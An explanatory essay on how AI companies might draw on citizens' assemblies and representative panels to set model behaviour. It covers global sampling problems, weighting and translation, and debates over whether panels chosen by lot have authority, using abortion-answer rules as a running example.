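An assembly on model behaviour could work in the same way. Members could vote on whether a model asked about abortion should set out the main positions, give a verdict or ask why the user wants to know. They could then vote again on particular cases, such as a 14-year-old user or someone who is already at a clinic. Engineers could have a model apply the draft rules to new questions and show members the answers, so that they could correct any rule that didn't work as they intended.

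Assemblies may be better suited to governing AI than to writing instructions for it. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, when there would be no time to consult anyone. An assembly could also examine afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Members could do both jobs without knowing how to train a model, because both depend on judgment about what is acceptable.

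### The Citizens' Track

A coalition of universities, charities and participation specialists wants to connect local assemblies to international decisions on AI. It launched its plan for a Citizens' Track in July 2026, to coincide with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) cites as a precedent a similar track on climate policy, launched at COP30. Connected by Data also ran the UK's People's Panel on AI.

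The plan combines short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) calls on leaders to create "docking points", places in the international system where officials would hear and engage with the results. It also asks funders to support local assemblies and deliberation across borders, and practitioners to share reliable briefing material. In September the coalition held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

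The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a collection of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Most of these people must have taken part in exercises that were larger and probably less intensive than a citizens' assembly, since 80 assemblies of 150 people would have only 12,000 members in total.

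A docking point would at least give assemblies an audience, which several technology assemblies lacked. But it would be weaker than the rule in Ostbelgien unless officials also had to reply. Some of the plan's backers stand to gain from it. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists Missions Publiques as a supporter. This consultancy helped run the Belgian and virtual worlds panels, and Petit and Oleart report that it had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology.

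### An assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly that would help slow the development of the most powerful AI models. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, have supported a global assembly for several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for one alongside local assemblies.

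On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models to improve more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026) responded in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They argue that these statements are not enough, because the companies are competing with each other, as are the United States and China. Each side fears that its rivals will take the lead if it slows down.

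They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone would prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will cooperate.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a rival thinks the other will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which is better than racing when p is above 75%. The rivals can therefore cooperate without a world government forcing them to, as long as each has good reason to trust the other.

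Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. That would not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

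Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the other side slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at any value of p. The rivals would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not stop them. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military superiority might well see it that way. An assembly could still help by making it politically damaging to race, but it would need influence over governments that had no obligation to listen.

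The assembly's members would also have to rely on the evaluators' reports for facts, because they could not inspect a data centre or tell whether a company was secretly training a larger model. But they could judge whether the evaluators were independent enough and whether the thresholds were acceptable, questions the companies now largely answer themselves.

Time is another difficulty. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, also by Landemore, suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to organise a global deliberation. It discusses using AI models to combine contributions from huge numbers of people, but says the result would have limited legitimacy if the contributors were unrepresentative. Such a consultation could be much quicker than an in-person assembly, but if the companies ran it, it would lack the independence that Landemore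 and Tang want from a witness.

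## How can one sample the whole world?

Some AI models have users in nearly every country, so a company might take all of humanity as its target population. A global sample has the same problems as a national one, including self-selection and dropout, and others of its own. Nobody has a list of the world's 8.3 billion people. Organisers also have to divide places in the sample among countries of very different sizes and ask the same question in many languages.

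### No list of everyone

Hadfield and Konya (2026) note in *The Global Representativeness Index* that the world has no complete list like the registers and postal lists that organisers use for national samples. National records also vary in quality. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over 100 million people, held a census in 1984 and then went more than 40 years without another, so any quotas or weights for the country rest on estimates. Better records still miss people. According to Participedia, an online archive of participation projects, a global climate assembly in 2021 avoided censuses and electoral registers because they are less likely to include refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people.

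Online recruitment doesn't need a list, but it excludes everyone who is offline. In November 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion are offline (ITU 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. It is also higher in urban areas (82%) than in rural ones (63%), and higher among men (79%) than women (74%).

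Suppose that about 30% of people in a low-income country are online, and that 60% of them want a model to give a neutral answer about abortion, compared with 40% of people who are offline. Support in the whole population would be about 46%, so even a perfect sample of internet users would wrongly show that a majority wants a neutral answer.

Paid research panels reach even fewer people. Members need free time, a way to receive money and often good English, so in many countries they are mainly educated people in cities.

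### Dividing 1,000 places between countries

Suppose a company wants 1,000 people from the UN's 193 member states. India has about 17.8% of the world's population, the United States 4.3%, Kenya 0.7% and a country of one million people 0.012%. The table compares three ways to divide the 1,000 places among the countries. Each weight is the country's share of the world's population divided by its share of the places.

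| | In proportion to population | Equal quotas | In proportion to the square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 178 places, weight 1 | 5.2 places, weight 34 | 46 places, weight 3.8 |
| United States | 43 places, weight 1 | 5.2 places, weight 8.2 | 23 places, weight 1.9 |
| Kenya | 7 places, weight 1 | 5.2 places, weight 1.4 | 9 places, weight 0.8 |
| Country of one million | 0.12 places, weight 1 | 5.2 places, weight 0.02 | 1.2 places, weight 0.1 |
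| Effective sample size for the world | 1,000 | about 70 | about 500 |

Allocating places in proportion to population gives the most precise result for the world but little information about most countries. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for India, 15 for the United States and 37 for Kenya. A country of one million people has only a one in eight chance of getting a single place.

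With equal quotas, which look fairer to small countries, the company samples only five people in each country and learns almost nothing about any of them. The margin of error for the world also grows from 3 points to about 12, because about ten people have to represent China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population. If the company doesn't weight the answers by population, each person in the smallest country has nearly 1,500 times as much influence as each Indian, and the result describes the average country instead of the average person. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, weights countries equally and acknowledges this limitation.

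A common compromise is to oversample small countries and give their answers less weight in the global result. Hadfield and Konya suggest the square-root rule in the last column, which keeps about half the precision of the global result. The rule still gives Kenya only nine places. A 10-point margin of error in every country would require about 96 people from each, or 18,500 in total.

Setting quotas for regions, as PRISM did outside Britain and the United States, is cheaper. However, a region's quota can be met even when most of its countries are missing. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), PRISM's African participants came from only one country and its South American participants from two.

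A third of the participants in OpenAI's 19-country exercise were American. Weighting them down to their share of the world's population would reduce the effective sample from 1,000 people to about 720 at best, which is a tolerable loss. But weighting could not add people from the 170 or so countries that had no participants.

### The same question in different languages

About 1.5 billion people, less than a fifth of the world, speak English, and many of them could not easily compare two long answers written in English. OpenAI's rule that participants must read English therefore excluded most people. Such a rule also skews the sample within each country. In India and Kenya, for example, people who read English comfortably tend to be better educated and to live in cities. Education quotas can correct only part of this, because a farmer who reads English may have different views from neighbours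 who don't.

Translating a survey lets more people answer it but can change the questions. Suppose a survey asks whether a model should stay "neutral" on abortion. If the nearest word in another language suggests indifference, fewer people will agree, and researchers may mistake a difference in wording for a difference in values. Researchers often check for this with back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original text translates it back into the original language. Back-translation catches mistakes more reliably than it catches changes in tone. Researchers can also test whether answers to related questions correlate in the same way in each language. *Conditional Values* did not test whether its questions were equivalent across languages, so some of the differences it finds between countries could come from translation.

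A model's answers can change with the language too. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 models and found that the models' English answers nearly always expressed secular values and an emphasis on self-expression. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards tradition and security. So if raters write their own prompts, those writing in Hindi may be choosing between different kinds of answers than those writing in English.

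People also differ in how they use rating scales. Whatever the question, some tend to agree with most statements, and some avoid the ends of the scale. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country study of people who use AI for emotional support, warns that cultural differences in these habits, called response styles, may distort its comparisons.

Suppose people in two countries are evenly divided on neutral answers, but in one country a fifth of people agree with any statement. Support there will appear to be 60%. Researchers could detect this by also asking about the opposite statement, because 60% would agree with that too. The comparisons used in preference training avoid much of the problem, since a rater choosing between two answers has no statement to agree with. Someone who scores everything between 40 and 60 can also rank four answers as clearly as someone who uses the whole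 scale.

### A lottery of places

The Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change that met online in 2021, tried to select people at random without a list of names. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes the method:

1. Organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using NASA data on population density to make crowded areas more likely to be chosen.
2. They found a community organisation near each point to act as a host.
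3. Each host looked for about four to six possible members, mostly by talking to people in the street and knocking on doors.
4. From the resulting pool of 675, a second lottery chose 100 members who matched the world's population on gender, age, education, geography and attitude to climate change.

This method works well for small countries. A country of one million people, whose share of a 100-member assembly would be about 0.012 of a seat, can have about a 1.2% chance of getting a whole one. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) lists the 49 countries and territories that the lottery selected. China and India had 18 points each and the United States had five, all close to their shares of the world's population. But with only 100 points, some mismatches are hard to avoid. Singapore, with about 6 million people, got a point, while Japan,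 with over 120 million, did not.

The lottery reached people that online panels rarely include. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reports that 60% of members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, and that 70% earned $10 a day or less. They spoke 39 languages, according to i4Policy's *Global Assembly*.

The weakest step was the third. Hosts were not supposed to recruit anyone they knew, but the pandemic made door-knocking impossible in many places, and some hosts worked in areas with violent crime or armed conflict. One host in Latin America considered it too dangerous to approach strangers. Some hosts instead turned to friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. A person's chance of entering the pool then depended partly on whether they knew the host, and the second lottery could not correct this. Curato and colleagues also suggest, more sympathetically, that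 a host in a close-knit community may know almost everyone.

Language remained a problem after selection. English was the assembly's common language and translation quality was uneven, so some members may not have been able to express their views fully. Members' backgrounds were also more varied than the opinions they expressed. About 32% did not think climate change was a crisis when they joined, but few statements in the discussions questioned its urgency. Curato and colleagues suggest that the experts may have influenced what members thought was open to debate. Their criticisms are more convincing because Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

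A successor met from January to March 2026 to discuss food and climate. *Global assemblies*, by Global Citizens' Assembly, reports that it had 105 members from more than 60 countries and that local hosts again helped recruit them. An algorithm chose one person for each point on the map while balancing the whole group, according to the same organisation's *The Civic Assembly*. Global Citizens' Assembly says the lottery slightly favoured places at higher risk from climate change. This was a reasonable choice for a discussion, because the 2021 lottery had missed the Pacific islands and several other badly affected places, but it made the assembly less proportional. Organisers of a global assembly on the pace of AI would find it harder to decide which places to favour, because nobody has a comparable map of the risks from AI.

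### Online panels across many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on public consultations with Anthropic and OpenAI, also runs Global Dialogues, a regular international survey about AI. On its *Global Dialogues* page, the organization invites companies and governments to commit to taking the results into account.

Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, explains how the recruitment platform Prolific finds about 1,000 participants for each round. Each region's share of the places equals its share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia gets 8.5%. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by country and sex. In regions where people are harder to reach, it accepts participants from any country, first come, first served. The survey is available in seven languages, and software translates participants'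 comments so that others can vote on them.

Prolific's article calls the sample "genuinely globally representative". Hadfield and Konya, one of whom works for the Collective Intelligence Project, reach a less flattering conclusion. They score a sample with this formula:

score = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the sample and qᵢ is its share of the world's population. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to move to other groups to make it match.

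Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scored an average of 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For combinations of country, gender and age it averaged only 0.34, although even an ideal sample of 1,000 would score no more than about 0.79. The sample therefore had roughly the right number of people from each continent but not from each country, as one would expect when places go to whoever comes first.

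Correcting the imbalance reduces the effective sample size. The average round had 1,075 participants, but its effective sample size was only 189 after Hadfield and Konya weighted it by country, gender and age. Weighting alone would reduce it to about 350, and the rest of the loss comes from leaving out participants who did not match any group in the population data. Weighting by country and by urban or rural area instead reduced the effective sample size to about 96, because so few participants lived in rural areas. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error would be 7 points with the first weighting and 10 points with the second. Both margins understate the error because they leave out any bias from self-selection.

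For its Community Alignment dataset, Meta recruited more people than PRISM did, from fewer countries. Zhang and colleagues asked a data-labelling company to recruit participants who matched the users of generative AI in five countries by age, gender, education and ethnicity, so the target population excluded people who did not use it. About two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM.

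The company still missed many of its targets. In India, 69% of the raters were men, 4% were 55 or older and 82% had completed post-secondary education. In several countries, people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Even raters who compared answers in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English, because the instructions were in English and staff checked written explanations in English.

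Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave from underrepresented groups. They then used Flanigan and colleagues' selection algorithm to pick 2,215 of the 3,603 raters, balanced within each country on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance the group on education, and 74% of its Indian raters had still completed post-secondary education.

### Phone calls and home visits

Phone surveys can reach many people who are offline. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 or over own a mobile phone, according to ITU, while 32% of the population uses the internet. But it is hard to compare two long answers by listening, so phone surveys suit short questions better than ratings.

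Interviewers who visit people at home can reach those who have no phone or cannot read. A typical survey draws small areas at random, with more populous areas more likely to be chosen. Interviewers then follow a fixed rule to choose households and draw one adult from each. The Global Assembly also drew places by lottery, but the survey's fixed rule leaves interviewers much less freedom to pick people they know.

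The World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, politics and other subjects, uses random sampling within countries and mostly face-to-face interviews. Hadfield and Konya found that its seven waves averaged about 57,600 people in 40 countries. The survey scored 0.20 for country, gender and age, lower than Global Dialogues, because it left out so many countries. But its effective sample size was 5,695, about 30 times that of Global Dialogues, and it is a much better guide to the countries it covers. However, its most recent completed wave took about five years, which is far too slow for questions about how a particular model behaves.

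Regional surveys do better on both measures when judged against their own regions. Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries, scored 0.53 for Africa and had an effective sample size of about 16,000. An AI company could pay to add a few questions to surveys like this instead of building its own global sample.

### Do countries differ more than the people in them?

Covering more countries matters most if people in different countries want different things from AI. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, balanced on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and chose one of four answers to each. Most sets of answers contrasted traditional with secular values, or security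 with self-expression.

Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. This is surprising because the two contrasts come from World Values Survey research, where they distinguish countries. Zhang and colleagues think the similarity may be due to their use of everyday prompts. The earlier research used questions on topics such as God, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable, so countries could still differ considerably in how they want a model to discuss abortion. The study also included no African country, and Indian participants could choose only Hindi or English.

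The regional differences in PRISM are uncertain, and training reward models on raters from one country has produced mixed results. Both findings lend some support to the same conclusion, but they don't settle the question.

Differences between countries can still matter if the sample is badly unbalanced. If Americans' support for a neutral answer were 10 points higher than everyone else's, a panel that was one-third American would overstate support by about 3 points.

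For everyday requests, an unbalanced choice of people within each country may distort the result more than an unbalanced choice of countries. A company with a limited budget would probably learn more by recruiting rural and offline people in the countries it already covers than by adding English-speaking graduates from 20 more capital cities.

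## What authority does a representative group have?

Suppose a company assembled a perfectly representative group of the people its model affects, and 60% of them wanted the model to stay neutral about abortion. The company would know what most people want, but it might still question whether it has to comply, and the other 40% might ask why they should accept the result.

### Three roles for raters

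A representative group's authority depends partly on what the company asked its members to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In *extension*, they apply the designers' own judgment to new cases. In *evidence*, they help the designers learn about the world or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, they settle the matter, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they disagree.

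| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | Is disagreement among raters a warning sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample | Would people here find this offensive? | No |
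| Authority | A representative group chosen at random | Should the model be able to say this? | No |

Mixing the roles causes problems for companies. Screening for agreement with staff, for example, makes sense only for extension. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could judge harmlessness by the company's standards, the community's or her own. If raters interpret the instruction differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of these standards.

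### True, offensive or off limits?

Three questions about an answer on abortion show when representativeness matters.

On factual questions, such as medical risks, expertise matters more than representativeness. A large group can be very reliable about facts, but only if its members tend to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But a perfectly representative panel would share common misconceptions, and if one of these reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

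Whether an answer is offensive in a particular community depends on what people there think, so a representative sample is the obvious way to find out. This works only if people have a view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those flips may be due to chance, because removing raters leaves fewer votes on each prompt. Even so, a representative sample clearly doesn't guarantee a good measurement of what people think.

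Reasonable people disagree about whether a model should refuse to say if abortion is wrong, and no outside standard settles the question. Coyne thinks a company may follow its own preferences on matters of style, such as how excited a model sounds, because the model is its product, but that it would be more responsible to seek binding input from the community on political controversies.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, for example, but Coyne leaves it to the public to decide whether a model should state that fact or refuse to discuss it. He therefore recommends collecting judgments on each question separately, from raters chosen in different ways. Someone must still decide what to do when an answer is true but offensive, and staff, experts or a representative panel could make that decision.

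### The case for letting a panel decide

The argument that a panel chosen by lot has authority goes roughly like this:

1. People affected by a decision deserve a say in it.
2. There are too many of them for everyone to deliberate together.
3. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of being among those who do.
4. A panel chosen by lottery may therefore decide for everyone.

The first premise is plausible for political questions, but "a say" could mean a vote or just a chance to be heard. The second is true of deliberation but not of voting, since millions of people can vote in a referendum. The third is true only of an ideal lottery, because most people invited to real panels decline. Even an ideal lottery gives each person a very small chance of taking part. In a country with 40 million adults, someone eligible for 60 annual panels of 1,000 people would have about a 1 in 670 chance of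 ever serving.

Equal chances also aren't enough to support the conclusion. A lottery that picked one person to rule the country would give everyone an equal chance, but few people would accept the winner's orders. The majority of a large random group will usually agree with the majority of the public, while one person picked at random often won't. The argument therefore depends on the panel resembling the public as well as on the draw being fair. Coyne adds that a company must agree to be bound, because being representative doesn't by itself give raters authority over it.

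Hélène Landemore, who has called for a global assembly on AI, defends lotteries more broadly. She argues that elections favour people who stand out, so in practice most citizens never get near power, whereas a lottery treats everyone as fit to govern. In *Politics without politicians*, Landemore (2026) wants ordinary people to govern as temporary stewards of the common good rather than as a career.

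But even Landemore does not think a lottery is enough. In a 2022 symposium on her earlier work, she wrote that the legitimacy of the whole system also requires referendums in which everyone can vote. The global assembly that she and Tang propose could not meet that requirement, because nobody can hold a world referendum.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero bases his case for selection by lot more on results. Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014) reports his argument that modern policy is too complex for voters to hold politicians to account, and that powerful interests find elections easy and worthwhile to capture. He would replace the general-purpose parliament with single-issue legislatures chosen by lot.

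A lottery removes the need for campaign donations, but Boston Review's *Lottocracy* objects that lobbyists could still capture legislators after the draw, and that Guerrero's safeguards against this might work just as well for elected politicians. An AI company would be a particularly well-funded lobbyist, and if it also ran the panel, it would have exclusive access to the members for several weekends.

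Both defences compare lotteries with elections. Nobody elected the staff who write a model's rules, so a panel could improve on current practice even if it would be a poor substitute for a parliament.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks panels should advise and provoke debate but not decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she grants for the sake of argument that a panel mirrors the public perfectly. She argues that outsiders can't simply trust such a panel, because it will be divided if the public is, and its majority will not share the values of everyone outside. Outsiders also can't hold that majority to account.

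In one of her examples, someone who trusts the advice of Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, can't also trust the opposite advice of the Pro-Life Action League. If they don't know which side the panel's majority took, they have no reason to defer to it. If they find out and agree, they are trusting their own judgment rather than the panel's.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls this kind of trust "blind deference". People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have reached after careful thought. Agreeing in advance to defer does not make it self-government. Citizens who freely hand all decisions to a dictator are not governing themselves, even if they can later change their minds.

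She overstates her case when she claims that outsiders have no more reason to identify with a panel's majority than with its minority. If an ideal panel divides 60 to 40 after deliberating, we can expect that about 60% of outsiders would have sided with the majority had they deliberated too. Someone with no idea where they stand therefore has a modest reason to defer to the majority. That reason may be enough for an obscure question, such as how a model formats its citations, but it is much weaker for abortion, because most people know which of their values are at stake and can guess which side they would take.

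One reply from defenders of panels is that almost everyone is an outsider to parliaments and courts too. Lafont answers that voters can at least pick representatives who share their values, whereas nobody can pick who is selected by lot.

A better reply is that people needn't defer blindly to a panel that explains itself. Panel members can publish their reasons and answer questions in public, much as officials chosen by lot in ancient Athens had to account for their conduct at the end of their term. Panel members also return to ordinary life under the rules they made, which gives them a reason to take other people's concerns seriously. Explanations let outsiders judge a decision but not change it, so this reply answers only part of the objection.

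Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which found that people outside an assembly were more willing to accept its decision if they saw its members as similar to themselves. People wanted enough members who shared the characteristic most relevant to the issue, but also members from the opposing camp. This suggests that a panel on abortion would gain more acceptance by including a range of religious views than by matching the census on age. But as Lafont says, people can accept a decision that isn't legitimate.

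### Does an informed panel still represent the public?

A citizens' assembly is useful because its members learn things that most people don't know, but the more they learn, the less they may think like everyone else. Once their views change, the company that convened them can no longer say that the panel thinks what the public thinks. The company could have saved money by running a poll if their views had stayed the same.

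James Fishkin, the inventor of deliberative polling, replies that the panel shows what the public would think if it had time and good information. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan on replacing the state pension with individual investment accounts. Before the discussions, 69% of participants supported the change, a share similar to that in the wider public. Afterwards only 29% did, apparently because participants had realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. The government has to follow some majority, and Fishkin thinks it should follow the one that has thought about the question. He compares this to a jury trial, where nobody would convict a defendant on a vote taken before the trial.

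This is a good argument for listening to the panel, but in Coyne's terms it makes the panel a source of evidence about informed opinion. It doesn't give the panel authority, because people who would have agreed to something have not agreed to it. Lafont warns that a panel could become a "usurper" if it claimed to speak for a public that still held the opposite view.

Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to have everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to discuss public issues in local gatherings of about 500. A country with 40 million adults would need 80,000 gatherings. Fishkin now hopes to cut the cost by holding the discussions online with automated moderators. Deliberation by everyone would answer the complaint that outsiders had no chance to take part, but no AI company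 could organise it for each change to a model's rules.

As a much cheaper test, a company whose panel changed its mind could show the panel's reasons to a new random sample of the public, and show a second sample only the original question. If the reasons moved the first sample in the same direction as the panel, the company would have some evidence that they could persuade people outside the panel. If they didn't, it would be risky to describe the panel's view as the public's considered opinion.

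### Outvoted in a perfect sample

A representative panel ensures that minorities are present, but they can still lose every vote. In PRISM, all-White panels tended to choose models that served non-White people worse. Better sampling would help with that problem, but not when most of the public is content with something that hurts a few people.

Suppose a certain kind of joke harms a minority that makes up 10% of the public. Everyone in the minority wants a rule against such jokes, and so do 30% of other people. A perfectly representative panel would reject the rule, because only 37% of its members would support it. If the organisers doubled the minority's seats, support would rise to 44% and the rule would still fail.

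Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when the people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A minority that loses every time can't expect that, so it needs protection that doesn't depend on winning votes, such as a list of rights that no panel can override and that someone has the power to enforce. In the 2022 symposium that Mansbridge introduced, the legal scholar Ethan Leib makes the same point about assemblies in general, warning that without such a check they might ban minarets, as Swiss voters did in a 2009 referendum.

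A company could write these protections into a model's rules before convening a panel. But the company would then be choosing which rights the panel couldn't change, and a long enough list would leave the panel with little to decide. Human rights law is a better starting point than the company's own list, because the company can't shorten it when a result is inconvenient.

Lafont acknowledges that panels can also help minorities. If a random group of citizens hears a minority's case and comes to agree with it, the minority can challenge public opinion by citing the result as evidence that other people might change their minds if they listened. She sees this as one of the best uses for panels, and it doesn't require giving them any power to decide.

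### When it helps to have someone similar in the room

Hanna Pitkin worried that people who merely resemble a group aren't accountable to it. In 1999 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued that resemblance can nevertheless be worth its costs in four situations:

- A group has good reason to distrust outsiders, so its members speak more openly to someone like them.
- A group's interests on an issue are still unclear, so its representatives have to work them out as they go.
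- Other people have treated the group as unfit to govern, and seeing its members in power helps to change that.
- The group has suffered discrimination, and having its own representatives makes the system more legitimate in its eyes.

Unclear interests are especially common with AI. A deaf person may have firm views about subtitles but none yet about how a model should summarise a conversation in sign language. A hearing representative could pass on the views about subtitles after a short briefing. But if a new proposal came up during a debate, a deaf member would be much more likely to notice any problems with it.

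The benefit of a representative group's experience depends on its members being able to raise new points. A rater who only chooses between answer A and answer B cannot say that both are based on a mistake about deaf people. A company could balance its raters perfectly and still gain little from their experience. It would learn more by letting them write comments, or by having a smaller group meet with the staff who draft the rules.

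Mansbridge's list also helps decide which groups need guaranteed seats. It favours groups with a history of mistrust or exclusion, and groups whose needs the designers have not yet understood. Left-handed people make up a larger share of the population than many ethnic minorities, but none of the four reasons gives them much of a claim to reserved seats on a panel about abortion.

### Participation as publicity

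A company can hold a well-designed consultation and ignore the result, as the companies' vetoes over earlier panels show. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described an eight-rung "ladder" of citizen participation. At the bottom, officials manipulate people or try to cure them of their complaints. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform people, consult them or give a few of them committee seats, but keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, from partnership up to full citizen control.

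By this standard, the consultations that Anthropic and OpenAI have held belong in the middle of the ladder, even though their samples were far more balanced than a typical public meeting. A group's power is separate from how representative it is, since a company can give no power to a perfectly representative sample or give a veto to three unrepresentative activists.

Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to machine learning in 2020. They warned of "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a system look fairer than it is. They also pointed out that much participation is work. People who label data or test a model improve a company's product, often without recognition or fair pay, and calling them participants can hide this.

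Sponsors also have power before a panel meets, because they decide whether to hold one. Democracy.Community, reviewing Landemore's latest book, objects that politicians created and filtered every successful assembly she cites. In the 2022 symposium, the political scientist Christopher Achen argues that polls already showed a majority for change on abortion, and that Irish politicians used an assembly because nobody in government wanted to take the blame for defying the Catholic Church.

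Landemore replies that if politicians could not bring themselves to act without the assembly, then the assembly made a difference. She is probably right, but the view she is answering could also be correct, because an assembly can help leaders do what they already want to do without having any power to make them do something else.

A company can overstate a panel's influence by reporting how many of its recommendations it adopted. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations, and the company already favoured 12 of them. If it adopts those and rejects the other eight, it can truthfully announce that it accepted 60% of the public's proposals, although the panel has changed nothing. A better measure is the number of recommendations that the company had opposed but then adopted. Outsiders can calculate this only if the company publishes its own position before the panel meets.

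### What a binding commitment would involve

A company could avoid much of this criticism by promising in advance to do what a panel decides. The promise would need a narrow question, a deadline and a published list of exceptions, such as rules that would break the law. Someone outside the company would need to judge whether it had kept its promise. For example, the panel might decide whether a model should state a view on abortion to adults in a particular country, and a new panel might review that decision after two years.

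A company that won't go that far could let the panel's decision take effect after 60 days unless the company publicly rejects it and explains why. The company would keep its veto, but it could no longer block a decision by doing nothing.

One good reason to be cautious about binding panels is that, as Coyne points out, keeping decisions with the designers also keeps them responsible for any harm. If a binding panel makes a bad rule, the panel will have disbanded, and the company can say it was only following instructions. A company that promises to be bound by a panel should therefore accept liability for the results, just as it would if its own staff had written the rule. Liability would give the company a reason to explain the risks to the panel properly, but might also tempt it to give the panel only safe questions.

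A promise also can't fully answer Lafont's objection. A company has power over its own model, so it can hand some of that power to a panel, much as governments set up independent agencies. The panel would then have authority over the company, but the company can't give it the public's consent, because the company never had it. People who disagreed with the rule would still have to live with a decision made by strangers.

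An elected parliament could give a panel some of the authority that a lottery alone cannot. It could pass a law requiring companies to put certain questions to the panel and follow the result, and voters who disliked the arrangement could elect a government that promised to repeal it. But the authority that came from this law would stop at the border, and the same model would still answer questions about abortion in countries where nobody had voted for that parliament.
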